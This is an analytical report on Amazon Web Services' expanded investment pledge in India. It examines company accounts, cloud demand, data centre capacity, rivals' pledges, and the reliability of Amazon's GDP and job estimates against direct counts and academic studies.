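| Year to March | Estimated spending on fixed assets (₹ crore) | New share capital (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,200 | 150 |
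| 2022 | 7,100 | 7,500 |
| 2023 | 9,300 | 7,000 |
| 2024 | 5,300 | 400 |
| 2025 | 14,000 | 9,800 |

AWS opened its Hyderabad Region between March 2022 and March 2023, and the opening shows in the company's accounts. In March 2022 the company had ₹2,885 crore of capital work in progress, meaning assets it had paid for but not yet put to use. A year later this had fallen to ₹849 crore, while the value of its finished buildings and equipment had more than doubled to ₹16,185 crore. A similar build-up of work in progress would be an early sign that it is spending the money pledged in June.

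Spending doesn't follow announcements closely. Amazon announced its $12.7 billion plan in May 2023, but its spending on fixed assets fell by 43% in the year to March 2024. The following year, it rose to more than two and a half times that lower level. The early drop didn't show that Amazon was failing to carry out the plan, and low spending in the first year after the June pledge wouldn't either.

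New share capital is the closest thing in these accounts to a measure of money arriving from abroad, because the company's foreign parent pays for new shares. It rises and falls with construction. The parent put in large sums in the two years around Hyderabad's opening, almost nothing the year after, and a large sum again when building resumed. India's official total for foreign direct investment would be less useful here because it combines many companies and includes profits that foreign-owned companies reinvest in the country.

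Infyner lists the company's paid-up share capital as ₹27,944 crore, about the same as in March 2025, so there is no sign yet of new money from the parent for the pledge, though the directory may be out of date. It lists the authorised capital, the most the company may issue under its current rules, as ₹50,000 crore, roughly double the ₹24,805 crore that Tofler lists from 2024. That leaves room for Amazon to put in about ₹22,000 crore more. But raising the limit costs a wholly controlled company very little, and Amazon may have done so well before June 2026.

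The company has no registered secured loans, so it has not been borrowing against its data centres to build more. It recorded ₹280 crore of interest in the year to March 2024, despite having no borrowings at the end of that year or the one before. The most likely explanation is long leases, because companies generally record part of a lease's cost as interest. If so, some of the spending in the table is the value of leases that AWS signed and will pay for over many years.

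None of these accounts can show whether Amazon has begun to spend the extra $13 billion. The latest balance sheet is for March 2025, and the next will be for March 2026, almost three months before the pledge. The accounts for the year to March 2027 will be the first to cover any time after the pledge, and the company will approve them in late summer 2027 if it keeps to its usual calendar.

### How often announced projects get built

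Some allowance for unfulfilled promises seems sensible, but the totals that Indian states publicise offer no basis for calculating it. *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028* (Aruna, 2026) reports that N. Chandrababu Naidu, the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, told a business summit in November 2026 that his state had attracted investment proposals worth ₹32.49 lakh crore since June 2024. That is about $340 billion, or seven times what Amazon plans to spend across India by 2030. The total covers only proposals, and calculating a completion rate would require following each one for years and deciding how to treat projects that shrink, change hands or open late. Naidu's opening date for the Google data centre, 15 August 2028, is more useful because anyone can check whether it is met.

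Even a well-measured average completion rate for Indian investment proposals would probably understate Amazon's chance of following through. A newcomer to the market may sign a memorandum before it has land, a grid connection, lenders or a single customer, and can fail if it lacks any of these. AWS has two working Regions in India, land in several places and a profitable local company with a rich parent. It can add a building to an existing campus and connect it to the network already there. Customers who already run systems in Mumbai or Hyderabad will also need more capacity there as they grow.

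Those advantages make Amazon unlikely to abandon its projects, but it could still slow them down. Because it owns its land and builds in phases, it can leave a plot empty for years at little cost, unlike a developer with loans to repay. Amazon's own record is also a small sample that overstates how often it follows through, since sites it considered and dropped leave fewer records than those it built. It did go ahead at Meerkhanpet, but it was laying another foundation stone there more than six years after obtaining environmental approval in early 2020.

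## What market data show about demand and competition

How fast Amazon builds on its Indian land will depend largely on how much computing it can sell. Jassy gave demand as the reason for the pledge and told CNBC-TV18 that the pace at which AI is growing in India is "really remarkable". But the figures he gave in *Amazon Doubles Down On India* were for AWS worldwide, where revenue had grown 28% in a year and the AI business had reached $15 billion a year. In Deccan Herald's *India a strategic market, bullish about our investment commitments*, Sandeep Dutta, the president of AWS in India and South Asia, also describes "very broad-based demand" in India but cites the worldwide $15 billion.

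Jassy also gave a slightly different reason during the visit. *亚马逊追加130亿美元投资印度，五年总投入超480亿* (2026), a Chinese trade news report from CBINEWS, says he told CNBC that cloud computing and AI had reached a turning point, and that in a change this large a company wants to be sure it is investing enough. This reason for building ahead of demand would hold even if Indian customers had all the computing they needed today.

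### What Indian customers pay AWS

The best public measure of Indian demand is the revenue of AWS India. This company resells and markets AWS services in the country, according to Amazon's *AWS expands AWS Marketplace in India* (2025). A separate company, Amazon Data Services India, runs the data centres. AWS India's revenue was ₹20,332 crore in the year to March 2026, up 22% on the year before, according to company filings reported in Suryamurthy's *Amazon Eyes Bigger India Bet After FDI Shift* (2026). Four years earlier it was ₹8,956 crore. The latest figure is worth between $2.1 billion and $2.4 billion, depending on the exchange rate.

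India's 22% growth is healthy but slower than AWS's worldwide growth, which was 28% in the last quarter of the same financial year. The gap would be wider in dollars because the rupee fell. AWS's worldwide growth has since risen to 37% in the second quarter of 2026 and 39.3% in the third, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Growth in India may have risen too, but the accounts that would show it are not due until well into 2027.

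Forecasts for the whole Indian market are mostly higher. The research firm Gartner expects Indian customers to spend $17.5 billion on public cloud services in 2026, 28.1% more than in 2025 (Free Press Journal, *India's Public Cloud Spending To Cross $17 Billion In 2026*). Gartner (2026) expects spending on rented computing and storage, the core of AWS's business, to grow 40%. Gartner sells research and conference tickets to the industry, and it released this forecast the week of its cloud conference in Mumbai. IDC (2025), a competitor, forecast that the market would grow from $10.9 billion in 2024 to $30.4 billion in 2029, or about 23% a year, which is almost exactly AWS India's average growth since 2022.

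AWS India's revenue equals roughly 15 to 17% of Gartner's total for 2025. Its share of the infrastructure market must be higher, because Gartner's total includes finished software, such as email and accounting programs, and AWS sells little of that. Published estimates don't show whether AWS leads in India. IDC (2024) reported only that the five largest vendors together held more than half the market. Amazon's worldwide share of infrastructure services is just under 30%, down from more than 32% in 2021, according to Synergy Research Group figures in Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025). Microsoft's Indian company has more revenue than AWS India, but that revenue includes a lot of ordinary software. It grew 27% to ₹28,754 crore in the year to March 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft India revenue jumps 27 percent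 in FY25* (2025).

The cloud plan comes to $4.2 billion a year, about twice AWS India's revenue in the year to March 2026. If that revenue keeps growing at 22% a year, it will total about $20 billion over the five years to March 2031, slightly less than AWS plans to spend in roughly the same period. If it grows at 40% a year, the total will be about $33 billion. Amazon doesn't have to recover the money by 2030, since the buildings will last much longer, though the servers may not. So the plan makes most sense if Amazon expects Indian sales to grow much faster than they have so far, or to use the machines for customers elsewhere.

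Indian companies' use of cloud and AI could grow faster, but this isn't guaranteed. Frost & Sullivan's *State of the Cloud, India, 2025* (2026), a commercial customer study, found that companies were adopting cloud services case by case and keeping many older systems running. Cushman & Wakefield's *India Data Center Market Overview* (2026) describes cloud use among Indian businesses as relatively low and the most demanding AI computing as at an early stage. Cushman & Wakefield, a property broker, treats this as a reason to expect growth, but it could equally mean that many companies don't yet have a use for AI that is worth paying for.

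### Full in Mumbai, a quarter empty in Hyderabad

Data centre space offers a second test of demand. Brokers measure the space in megawatts (MW), the electrical power available to the computers inside. Most published figures come from four brokers: Cushman & Wakefield, Knight Frank, Savills and CBRE. They earn fees when companies buy sites or rent space, so they gain from enthusiasm about the market, though their clients would notice a badly wrong vacancy rate.

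| Broker | Operating capacity | Recently added | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Frank, end of 2025 | 1,600 MW | 372 MW in 2025 | 8,300 MW more, with no end date |
| Cushman & Wakefield, mid-2026 | 1,789 MW | 178 MW in six months | 3,860 MW more by 2030 |
| Savills, mid-2026 | 1,800 MW | 258 MW in six months | Over 7,000 MW in total by 2030 |

The brokers agree on how much data center capacity is operating, but not on how much opened in the first half of 2026 or how much is in the pipeline. Knight Frank's larger pipeline figure includes sites where the developer has land but is still waiting for permits or power.

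Tenants took up 278 MW of data centre capacity in India in the first half of 2026, slightly more than the 258 MW that opened, according to Savills figures in The Realty Today's *India's Data Centre Infrastructure Reaches 1.8 GW with Rising Global Investments*. Cushman & Wakefield put the vacancy rate for colocation space at 7.9% in Mumbai and 28% in Hyderabad.

Hyderabad's vacancy rate covers only space for rent and leaves out buildings that cloud companies put up for themselves, so it doesn't show whether AWS has too much capacity there. AWS holds 46% of the city's live capacity, according to Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update 2025*, or about 70 MW. Much of the vacant space is also in older buildings, which can't easily power and cool densely packed AI servers, so a city can have empty space and still be short of AI computing.

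According to Knight Frank, AI accounted for 78% of the colocation capacity leased in India in 2025, up from 23% in 2024. This figure measures demand from the companies that run AI and cloud systems, not from the businesses that use them. It counts space that a cloud company leases for customers it expects next year the same as space leased for existing customers. AWS's own plans would also count. It has sought clearance for 473 MW of data centres at Taloja, nearly as much as the 509 MW that Cushman & Wakefield lists as under construction in all of India.

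### Indian customers and foreign ones

AWS can use a data centre in Mumbai to serve an Indian bank or a company in Frankfurt, so foreign customers could bring in revenue from machines that Indian customers don't need. But a server funded by the pledge and busy with foreign work adds to investment in India without adding to the computing available to Indians.

Nobody publishes how demand for servers in India divides between domestic and foreign customers, and the usual market figures can't be combined to work it out. Gartner measures spending by customers in India, including on servers abroad, while the brokers measure servers in India, including those used by foreign customers. AWS India's revenue has the same limitation as Gartner's total, because it presumably includes an Indian start-up's bill for servers in Oregon and excludes a foreign company's bill for servers in Hyderabad.

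The limited evidence suggests that AWS is building mainly for Indian customers. It is expanding two Regions that Indian banks and public bodies already use, and Amazon's June statement names only Indian customers. IDC's *India’s Enterprise Infrastructure Market Reaches New Heights* (2025) attributes the hyperscalers' expansion to local demand and to rules on where companies may keep data. Google, by contrast, is pairing its planned campus in Visakhapatnam, a port on the east coast, with a new landing point for international undersea cables, which would suit work for customers abroad. But Mumbai already has 13 cable landing stations, so AWS could also serve foreign customers from there.

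That share could grow. India's 2026 budget proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve customers abroad from Indian data centres. Jassy announced the extra $13 billion less than five months later, but Amazon hasn't said whether the tax change influenced the pledge.

### Rivals' pledges on the same terms

In December 2025, Dhanam Online's *Amazon announces $35 billion India investment, doubling Microsoft’s pledge* compared Amazon's pledge for all its businesses with Microsoft's $17.5 billion pledge for cloud and AI. Only about $8 billion of Amazon's $35 billion was for AWS, less than half of what Microsoft had promised.

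| Company | Sum | Period | Average per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, AWS only | Over $21 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $4.2 billion | Cloud and AI, mainly in two cities |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | $4.4 billion | Cloud and AI across India |
| Google | $15 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $3 billion | Visakhapatnam campus, with partners |
| Adani | $100 billion | To 2035 | About $10 billion | AI data centres and related infrastructure |
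| Reliance | $20 billion to $30 billion (estimate) | Not stated | Unknown | Jamnagar campus |

The extra $13 billion raised AWS's total pledge from well below Microsoft's to slightly above it, and its annual amount to about the same as Microsoft's. Competition could therefore explain the size and timing of the pledge as well as demand does. A bank or ministry choosing a cloud provider for the next ten years may care which one seems most committed to India, and so may the government. The two explanations are hard to separate because all three American companies presumably look at similar demand forecasts, and each has a reason to match the others' pledges even if it doubts those forecasts.

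The two Indian groups in the table, Adani and Reliance, are conglomerates with large energy businesses, and their plans are bigger but less certain. Cushman & Wakefield reports a $100 billion commitment by Adani, which runs five years longer than Amazon's and covers more than data centres. Reliance plans a campus of about 1,000 MW at Jamnagar, in the western state of Gujarat, and Knight Frank expected the first 120 MW in the second half of 2026.

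Adding up the pledges would overstate the competition Amazon faces, because some of these companies are customers of others. Google is developing its campus with AdaniConneX, Adani's data centre joint venture, and with Nxtra, which belongs to the telecoms company Airtel. Adani's $100 billion may therefore include buildings also counted in Google's $15 billion. Reliance has agreed to build a 168 MW data centre and lease it to Meta. In both cases, Indian companies supply buildings and power for an American company's AI systems.

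The sums also cover different costs. AirTrunk, a data centre landlord, plans to spend $30 billion on 5,000 MW in India by 2030, or $6 million per megawatt. Google's plan comes to about $15 million per megawatt. The most likely reason for the difference is that AirTrunk's tenants bring their own servers, while Google has to buy the chips. AWS's $21 billion also has to cover running costs.

### Five days of Amazon's spending

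Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on capital projects worldwide in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. The Indian cloud plan averages about 2% of that per year. The comparison is rough because the Indian figure includes some running costs, and the worldwide one covers robots and satellites as well as data centres. India accounts for about 1.5% of AWS's revenue, so Amazon is investing only slightly more there than current sales would suggest.

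Amazon's capital spending from July to September 2026 was $75.9 billion, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. At that pace, Amazon spends the Indian plan's yearly average in about five days. In July it raised its 2026 budget from $200 billion to $220 billion. The $20 billion increase exceeded the June pledge and nearly matched the whole five-year plan for AWS in India. Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027, which would reduce India's share unless it also raises its spending there.

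Amazon can afford the plan, though not entirely from the cash it earns. In the year to September, its operations brought in $168.3 billion, but its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026). It has to cover the difference from savings or by raising money. Its reported profits make its finances look stronger because they can include paper gains. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) point out in *Amazon postQ* that second-quarter profit included $53.4 billion from outside its normal operations, mostly related to its investments. Amazon can't spend paper gains on data centres unless it sells some of the investments or borrows against them.

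Stopping the whole cloud plan in India would close only about a tenth of the cash shortfall, so India would not be the obvious place to start if investors forced Amazon to save money. But the plan is small enough that Amazon could cut it, or add another $13 billion if Indian sales take off, without much effect on its worldwide results. Until the servers for an Indian building arrive, Amazon can also send the chips to Ohio or Frankfurt if customers there will pay more.

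### Too many data centres, or too few

Commitments to Indian data centres have grown much faster than data centre capacity. CBRE put total commitments at $126 billion by the end of 2025 and expected them to pass $180 billion in 2026, but it forecast only about 500 MW of new supply that year, according to Business Today's *India data centre capacity to jump 30% in 2026* (2026). If tenants keep taking space at the rate Savills measured in early 2026, they will need about seven years to fill the 3,860 MW that Cushman & Wakefield expects to open by 2030. Nationally, 14.9% of colocation space is already vacant. The Mainstream's *AI and cloud demand tighten India’s data centre capacity despite expansion pipeline*, which cites slightly earlier figures, gives a rate of 10.9% for the Asia-Pacific region.

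Some investors have the same worry about AI spending worldwide. Amazon's shares fell 7% after it published its third-quarter results on 29 October, even though AWS had just recorded its fastest growth in nearly five years. D'Innocenzio reports that investors were concerned about how quickly Amazon was using up cash, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, had alarmed the market the day before by reporting weaker growth than analysts expected. Some of the demand for AI computing also depends on money from the companies that supply it. The Next Web notes that Amazon has put up to $25 billion more into Anthropic. Anthropic buys computing from AWS. If investment in AI developers stopped, AWS would lose some sales that now look like independent demand.

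Jassy says AWS can't build fast enough. *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Gerut, 2026) reports that he expected the company to remain short of capacity even after spending the $220 billion. In October he told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up". He has an interest in defending the spending, but the results so far support him. Customers have signed contracts for $578 billion of AWS services that it has yet to deliver, more than three years' revenue at the current rate. The volume of text that customers process through Bedrock rose nearly seventeenfold in a year. Amazon projects that AWS's revenue will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

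None of those figures is for India, and a shortage in Virginia doesn't prove one in Hyderabad. Better evidence for India is Mumbai's low vacancy rate and the fact that tenants are still taking space slightly faster than developers open it. There is also reason to doubt that India will overbuild soon. Only 509 MW of Cushman & Wakefield's 3,860 MW pipeline is under construction, and many of the other projects may never get enough electricity. In the year to March 2025, India completed 42% less new transmission line than it had planned, according to Knight Frank, and a data centre can need up to 30 separate clearances. Developers can still abandon most of the pipeline cheaply if demand disappoints.

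If there is a glut, it will probably hurt landlords before it hurts AWS. A landlord with an empty hall has to find a tenant nearby, but AWS can use spare machines in Mumbai for customers abroad, unless their work has to stay in their own country. AWS also rents some of its space, so a glut would let it expand more cheaply. It could then give Indian customers all the computing it had planned and still spend less than $21 billion.

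## What economic models and direct counts say about jobs and growth

In June 2026 Amazon said that its investment in India would "create hundreds of thousands of jobs", but it did not say how many of them depended on the extra $13 billion. Its more specific estimates for earlier cloud plans come from an input-output model, which traces how spending in one industry creates output and jobs among its suppliers.

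### From a rupee of spending to a job

The model starts from a table of what each industry in a country buys from every other industry. In a study of its French data centres, AWS (2022) gives the example that a dollar spent on construction might go with 20 cents spent on electricity and other utilities. AWS combines tables like this, from the OECD or a national statistics office, with its own spending projections.

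Suppose AWS pays an Indian builder ₹100 crore, and every firm involved spends 40% of its revenue on supplies from other Indian firms. The builder buys ₹40 crore of steel, cement and electricity, its suppliers spend ₹16 crore on their own supplies, and so on. The payments add up to about ₹167 crore, which is ₹100 crore divided by 0.6. An input-output model does the same calculation for dozens of industries at once, using the formula x = (I − A)⁻¹f, where f lists AWS's purchases from each Indian industry, A lists how much each industry buys from the others per rupee of output, I is the identity matrix and x is each industry's total output.

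The modeller estimates jobs by multiplying each industry's output by the average number of workers it employs per rupee of output. At one full-time worker for every ₹10 lakh (1 million rupees) of output, the example gives about 1,670 jobs lasting a year. Of these, 1,000 are direct jobs at the builder and 670 are indirect jobs at its suppliers and their suppliers. The workers also spend their wages, which supports induced jobs in places such as shops and restaurants. If they earn ₹50 crore and save ₹10 crore, applying the same calculation to the remaining ₹40 crore adds 670 induced jobs.

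GDP includes only the value each firm adds to what it buys. In the example that is 60% of revenue, so ₹167 crore of output contains ₹100 crore of GDP, the same amount AWS spent. Every rupee AWS pays its suppliers becomes either income for someone in India or payment for an import, so direct and indirect GDP can't exceed the original spending. Induced spending adds at most another ₹40 crore in this example.

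Amazon describes similar steps in its methodology for wind and solar projects, and says it attributes investment there in a way consistent with its infrastructure estimates. Under this method, imported goods and services count as having no local impact.

### Where $1.84 of GDP per dollar comes from

Amazon's *AWS's long-term commitment in India to reach 1,36,500 crores* (2023) estimated that the $12.7 billion plan would add $23.3 billion to India's GDP by 2030 and support an average of 131,700 full-time-equivalent jobs a year. A full-time-equivalent job is one full-time job or several part-time jobs that add up to one. Amazon estimated that the $8.3 billion AWS plans to invest in Mumbai would add $15.3 billion to GDP and support 81,300 jobs.

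| AWS estimate | Investment | GDP | GDP per unit invested | Jobs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai, 2016 to 2022 | $3.7 billion | $4.6 billion | 1.24 | 39,500 |
| All India, to 2030 | $12.7 billion | $23.3 billion | 1.84 | 131,700 |
| Mumbai, to 2030 | $8.3 billion | $15.3 billion | 1.84 | 81,300 |
| France, 2017 to 2031 | €6 billion | €16.8 billion | 2.80 | 5,271 |
| Spain, ten years from 2021 | €2.5 billion | €1.8 billion | 0.72 | 800, then 1,300 |

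Amazon had already estimated 48,000 jobs a year for Hyderabad, the other part of the national plan. Adding Mumbai's 81,300 gives 129,300, which is within 2% of the national figure.

Amazon's ratio of $1.84 of GDP per dollar spent includes "the value added by AWS" to India's technology sector, which is roughly AWS's sales less what it pays suppliers. The supply chain alone can't produce more than a dollar of GDP per dollar spent, and importing much of the equipment lowers that further. The study of Spain by AWS (2021) gets €0.72 of GDP per euro without AWS's value added, while the French study gets €2.80 with it. If India's supply chain responds as Spain's does, building and running the data centres would account for about $9 billion of the $23.3 billion, and AWS's own business for the other $14 billion.

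Counting that business is legitimate because cloud services produced in India are part of its GDP. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) projects that sales from new AI data centres will add about as much to American GDP as the capital spending needed to expand them. But counting sales makes the $23.3 billion largely a forecast of AWS's revenue, so a shortage of customers would reduce the figure even if AWS spent all it had promised. The ratio for 2016 to 2022 may have been only 1.24 because a new data centre costs money for years before it earns much. Some of the GDP is also profit, which belongs to Amazon's shareholders, who may live outside India.

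The job estimates depend heavily on how many people an industry employs per unit of output. Over 15 years, the French plan supports about 13,000 years of full-time work per billion euros. The Indian plan supports about 83,000 years per billion dollars if it runs for eight years. In the United States, AWS estimated that investment of more than $108 billion had supported 29,800 jobs a year, according to Data Center Frontier's *AWS Says U.S. Cloud Computing Infrastructure Investment Exceeds $108 Billion*. That is less than a quarter of the yearly jobs estimated for the Indian plan, although the U.S. investment was more than eight times as large.

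India's lower wages explain part of the gap, because the same sum employs more people there. But the model applies an industry average to an unusual project. A contractor installing high-voltage equipment for AWS probably uses more machinery and fewer, better-paid workers than an ordinary Indian building firm, so the model may overestimate the number of jobs.

### What a fixed ratio leaves out

Input-output models assume unlimited labour and materials, so doubling the spending always doubles the estimated jobs. Every electrician who works on an AWS site counts as a job supported, including one who would otherwise have been wiring a hospital. Steel, land and grid connections may also be diverted from other projects. Economists call this crowding out. Hicks explains in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that because input-output models leave it out, they estimate gross jobs rather than net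 ones.

How much this matters in India depends on the job. Many Indians have too little work, so hiring a labourer for a data centre site may not leave a gap elsewhere. Engineers who can run a large cooling plant are scarcer, so AWS may well hire them away from other employers.

The model also assumes that industries keep buying from one another and from abroad in the proportions recorded in the table, which describes past years. The table will understate the local benefit if Indian factories start making more transformers and cooling equipment, and a ratio from 2023 will overstate it if AWS spends more of each dollar on imported AI chips than it used to. AWS can correct for some of this in its own spending projections, but it doesn't publish them for India. In a fact sheet on its Oregon data centres, AWS (2024) states that the dollar figures come from internal data and that no independent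 accounting firm has audited its methodology.

Applying the 2023 ratio to the $13 billion gives about $24 billion of GDP. That estimate is probably too high, mainly because of what the money will buy.

### Chips from abroad

AI investment has added less to American growth than the headline sums suggest, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, because the country imports much of the hardware. India probably imports an even larger share of its advanced chips, since Nvidia and Amazon design theirs in the United States and have them made mainly in East Asia. When Amazon buys an imported server for Hyderabad, the purchase counts as investment in India, but national accounts subtract the import, so it adds almost nothing to GDP that year.

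Amazon has not published the imported share of its Indian spending, so the following estimate is rough. It assumes that a fifth of the $13 billion goes on running costs, as in AWS's recent Indian accounts, and about nine-tenths of the rest on computing equipment, as in Amazon's 2020 plan for Hyderabad. Running costs would then take $2.6 billion, computing equipment $9.4 billion, and land, buildings and power equipment about $1 billion. If all the computing equipment were imported, about $3.6 billion, or 28 cents of each dollar, would go to suppliers and workers in India.

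That could be too low, since some servers and networking gear may come from Indian assembly plants. It could also be too high, because part of the money buys land, and land sales add almost nothing to GDP.

Amazon's wind and solar farms in India are a useful comparison for its data centres because Amazon's model of the farms assumes that developers import all materials and components. Amazon (2023) estimated that $349 million of investment in these projects contributed $87 million to GDP between 2014 and 2022, or 25 cents per dollar. This suggests that little of the spending on a project stays in the country when the equipment comes from abroad, although wind farms differ from data centres and these projects were still young in 2022.

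Imported chips add to GDP once customers pay to use them. How much they add depends more on how much customers use them and how long they last than on what Amazon paid for them.

### The 2.8 million jobs in Keystone's report

Amazon's best-known job figure covers the whole company. Amazon says Keystone Strategy found that the company supported about 2.8 million "direct, indirect, induced and seasonal jobs" in India in 2024, in technology, operations, logistics and customer support. Most of these jobs must be outside Amazon's cloud business, AWS, because even its forecast of 131,700 jobs a year would be less than 5% of the total.

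In its summaries, Amazon doesn't divide the 2.8 million among the four categories or say whether Keystone converted seasonal work into full-time equivalents. A six-week warehouse job before Diwali might therefore count the same as a permanent one, so the total is hard to compare with AWS's estimates, which use full-time equivalents.

Amazon calls Keystone an "independent economic consulting firm". Keystone Strategy's *Keystone Collaborates with Amazon on 2025 Economic Impact Study* describes the firm as having "partnered with Amazon" on studies of Amazon's effects in major markets, and invites readers to ask about buying similar work. Neither company says in its account who paid for the Indian report, though it was probably Amazon. The figure could still be correct, but outsiders would need Amazon's data on employees, contractors and sellers to check it.

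Keystone Strategy's figures for the United States show how much such totals can vary. One summary puts the number of American jobs Amazon supports at more than 3 million, and another puts it at nearly 5 million. Amazon's workforce can't explain a difference of almost 2 million, so Keystone probably counted different things.

The same problem affects the Indian figure. In December 2024, Amazon (2024) reported that it had created nearly 1.4 million direct and indirect jobs in India. Keystone's figure for the same year is twice as large, and the difference seems to come mainly from its inclusion of induced and seasonal jobs. Amazon publishes both numbers on a single page about its economic impact.

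### Targets that didn't move

With its June pledge, Amazon listed four targets for 2030: 3.8 million jobs, $80 billion of exports, 15 million small businesses and 4 million pupils. It had announced the same four in December 2025, alongside its plan to invest $35 billion, and it raised none of them when it added the $13 billion. It had first set the export target in December 2024.

Amazon left its job target at 3.8 million, though AWS's own method would have raised it to about 4 million. At the 2023 plan's ratio of jobs to spending, $13 billion over five years would support about 216,000 jobs a year. Amazon may have thought that ratio too high for AI equipment, or its December target may already have allowed for more cloud spending than it had announced. More likely, it set the target by adding a round one million to the 2024 figure and didn't recalculate after the new pledge. In December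 it had said the additional jobs would come from "business expansion" and from its growing warehouse and delivery network.

The other targets depend even less on data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad. Exports depend on Indian manufacturers finding customers abroad through Amazon's websites. The school programme is a curriculum, career tours, practical sessions and teacher training, none of which requires $13 billion of AWS equipment. The small-business target is vague about what counts. Amazon's examples are tools for sellers on its marketplace, such as Seller Assistant. Only about 1.7 million Indian sellers have ever used the marketplace, so most of the 15 million businesses would have to benefit in some other way.

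Amazon set similar targets in 2020, to reach by 2025, and Amazon says it exceeded all of them.

| Target for 2025 | May 2022 | December 2024 | Result Amazon claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million small businesses digitised | 4 million | 12 million | 12 million |
| $10 billion of exports, later raised to $20 billion | Nearly $5 billion | Nearly $13 billion | $20 billion |
| 2 million direct and indirect jobs | 1.16 million | Nearly 1.4 million | 2.8 million, including induced jobs |

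The small-business result is well above the target, though "digitised" can mean many things. Exports reached the higher target because they grew by about $7 billion in the final year, after averaging around $3 billion a year since May 2022.

Amazon's job claim doesn't hold up because the company promised 2 million direct and indirect jobs but judged that promise by a figure that also includes induced jobs. By the original definition, Amazon had reached 1.16 million jobs by May 2022 and nearly 1.4 million by December 2024. It would have needed to add more than 600,000 in 2025 to meet the target, after adding about 240,000 in the previous two and a half years. It probably missed the target, and it then used the broader definition to set the next one.

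### 110 trainees, and 7,000 jobs at HyperVault

Direct counts of workers are much smaller than any of these estimates. Amazon has trained 250 students in Hyderabad to work in data centres, in four groups over four years, and has hired 110 of them. AWS says it has trained more than 300 people across Mumbai and Hyderabad, and that "many" have joined Amazon.

The 110 are real people in lasting jobs, but they came through a single training programme, and AWS also recruits engineers, security specialists and former soldiers directly. AWS's Indian data centre company spent ₹206 crore on staff in the year to March 2025. If each employee cost an average of ₹20 lakh, which is only a guess, the company would have about 1,000 employees. That total wouldn't include guards, cleaners and electricians who work at the sites for other firms.

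AWS has published a more complete count for Ohio, where it had invested $6.3 billion by 2022. It reported that 990 Amazon employees in the state directly supported AWS that year, and that its suppliers had another 3,150 workers on site. That comes to about 660 jobs per billion dollars invested. AWS's estimate for India is more than 10,000 jobs a year per billion, though this also includes work away from the sites.

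Another developer's forecast for Hyderabad is closer to the Ohio count. In September 2026 HyperVault, a subsidiary of Tata Consultancy Services, announced an AI data centre campus of up to 1,000 MW there. The Pioneer's *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026) reports that the company and its partners expect to invest up to ₹70,000 crore (about $7.4 billion) and create around 7,000 direct and indirect jobs. That is about one job per ₹10 crore, compared with more than 12 in AWS's 2023 estimate.

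Part of this difference arises because AWS's method includes induced jobs, which the HyperVault forecast leaves out. AWS also averages construction and operating jobs over several years, while it is unclear from the HyperVault announcement whether its 7,000 jobs would exist during construction, afterwards or both. But on AWS's reasoning, HyperVault should create more jobs per rupee. Its investment comes to about ₹70 crore per megawatt, which suggests that customers will bring their own chips, so more of the money should go to Indian builders and suppliers. The gap is therefore a reason to doubt the AWS estimate, although the HyperVault figure comes from the developer and the state government and has no published method either.

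*Data Centers* (2026) reports a Brazilian study that estimated construction and permanent jobs separately. FGV Projetos, a consulting firm, did the study for two companies, including a data centre developer, and also used an input-output model. It estimated that a 100 MW AI data centre would generate about 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent jobs, or about 15% of the construction figure.

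### What happened in American counties

Economists can avoid some of the model's assumptions by measuring employment before and after data centres open. But companies choose places with good power, fibre and growth prospects, where employment might have risen anyway. Most of this research is on the United States, which has detailed county records.

Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarises a study by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright that uses cancelled projects to deal with this. Using data on about 1,500 facilities, they compared places that have data centres with places where developers announced and then cancelled them, 52 projects in all. Over the first decade after a large data centre opened, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications. Both industries start small, so in a typical county these increases come to only 100 to 200 jobs.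 Wages didn't change, and house prices rose by 2% to 5%.

Cancelled projects make a good comparison because developers had also thought those sites worth developing. But a developer may cancel a project because the local economy has weakened, which would make the estimates overstate the benefits of completed data centres. Bahar and Wright also revised their estimates after expanding their sample. Site Selection's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* reproduces an earlier version, in which total private employment rose by 4% to 5% and wages by 3% to 4%. Amazon donates to Brookings, which says that donations don't influence the findings.

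Hicks compared Texas counties that gained data centres with those that hadn't, using quarterly employment figures from 2000 to 2024. He found no net job gain in the information sector, which includes data centres. Employment rose in the narrow category that covers computing infrastructure, but losses elsewhere in the sector offset the increase. Some workers may have kept much the same job while their employer was reclassified. Each new data centre added about 195 jobs in non-residential building, the part of construction most likely to work on it.

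Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, found broader gains across American counties between 1995 and 2020. They predicted each county's data-centre growth by combining its distance to long-haul fibre and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980 with data-centre growth in China and the rest of the world, which no American county could have caused. They then measured only the effect of this predicted growth. Employment, the number of businesses and total income all rose, as did house and electricity prices. Construction jobs responded most in the early years, while the gain in data processing lasted.

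This method does more than compare the places companies chose with the places they didn't. However, counties with good fibre and many graduates may have gained from the internet in other ways, and the method would wrongly count some of those gains as effects of data centres. The data also end before the recent surge in AI construction.

The results vary with location as well as method. Georgia Tech reports that Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng found that location is decisive in whether a community gains much. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), a review of American research, concludes that estimated effects are usually smaller when methods account for displaced workers, and that lasting employment is modest compared with the investment.

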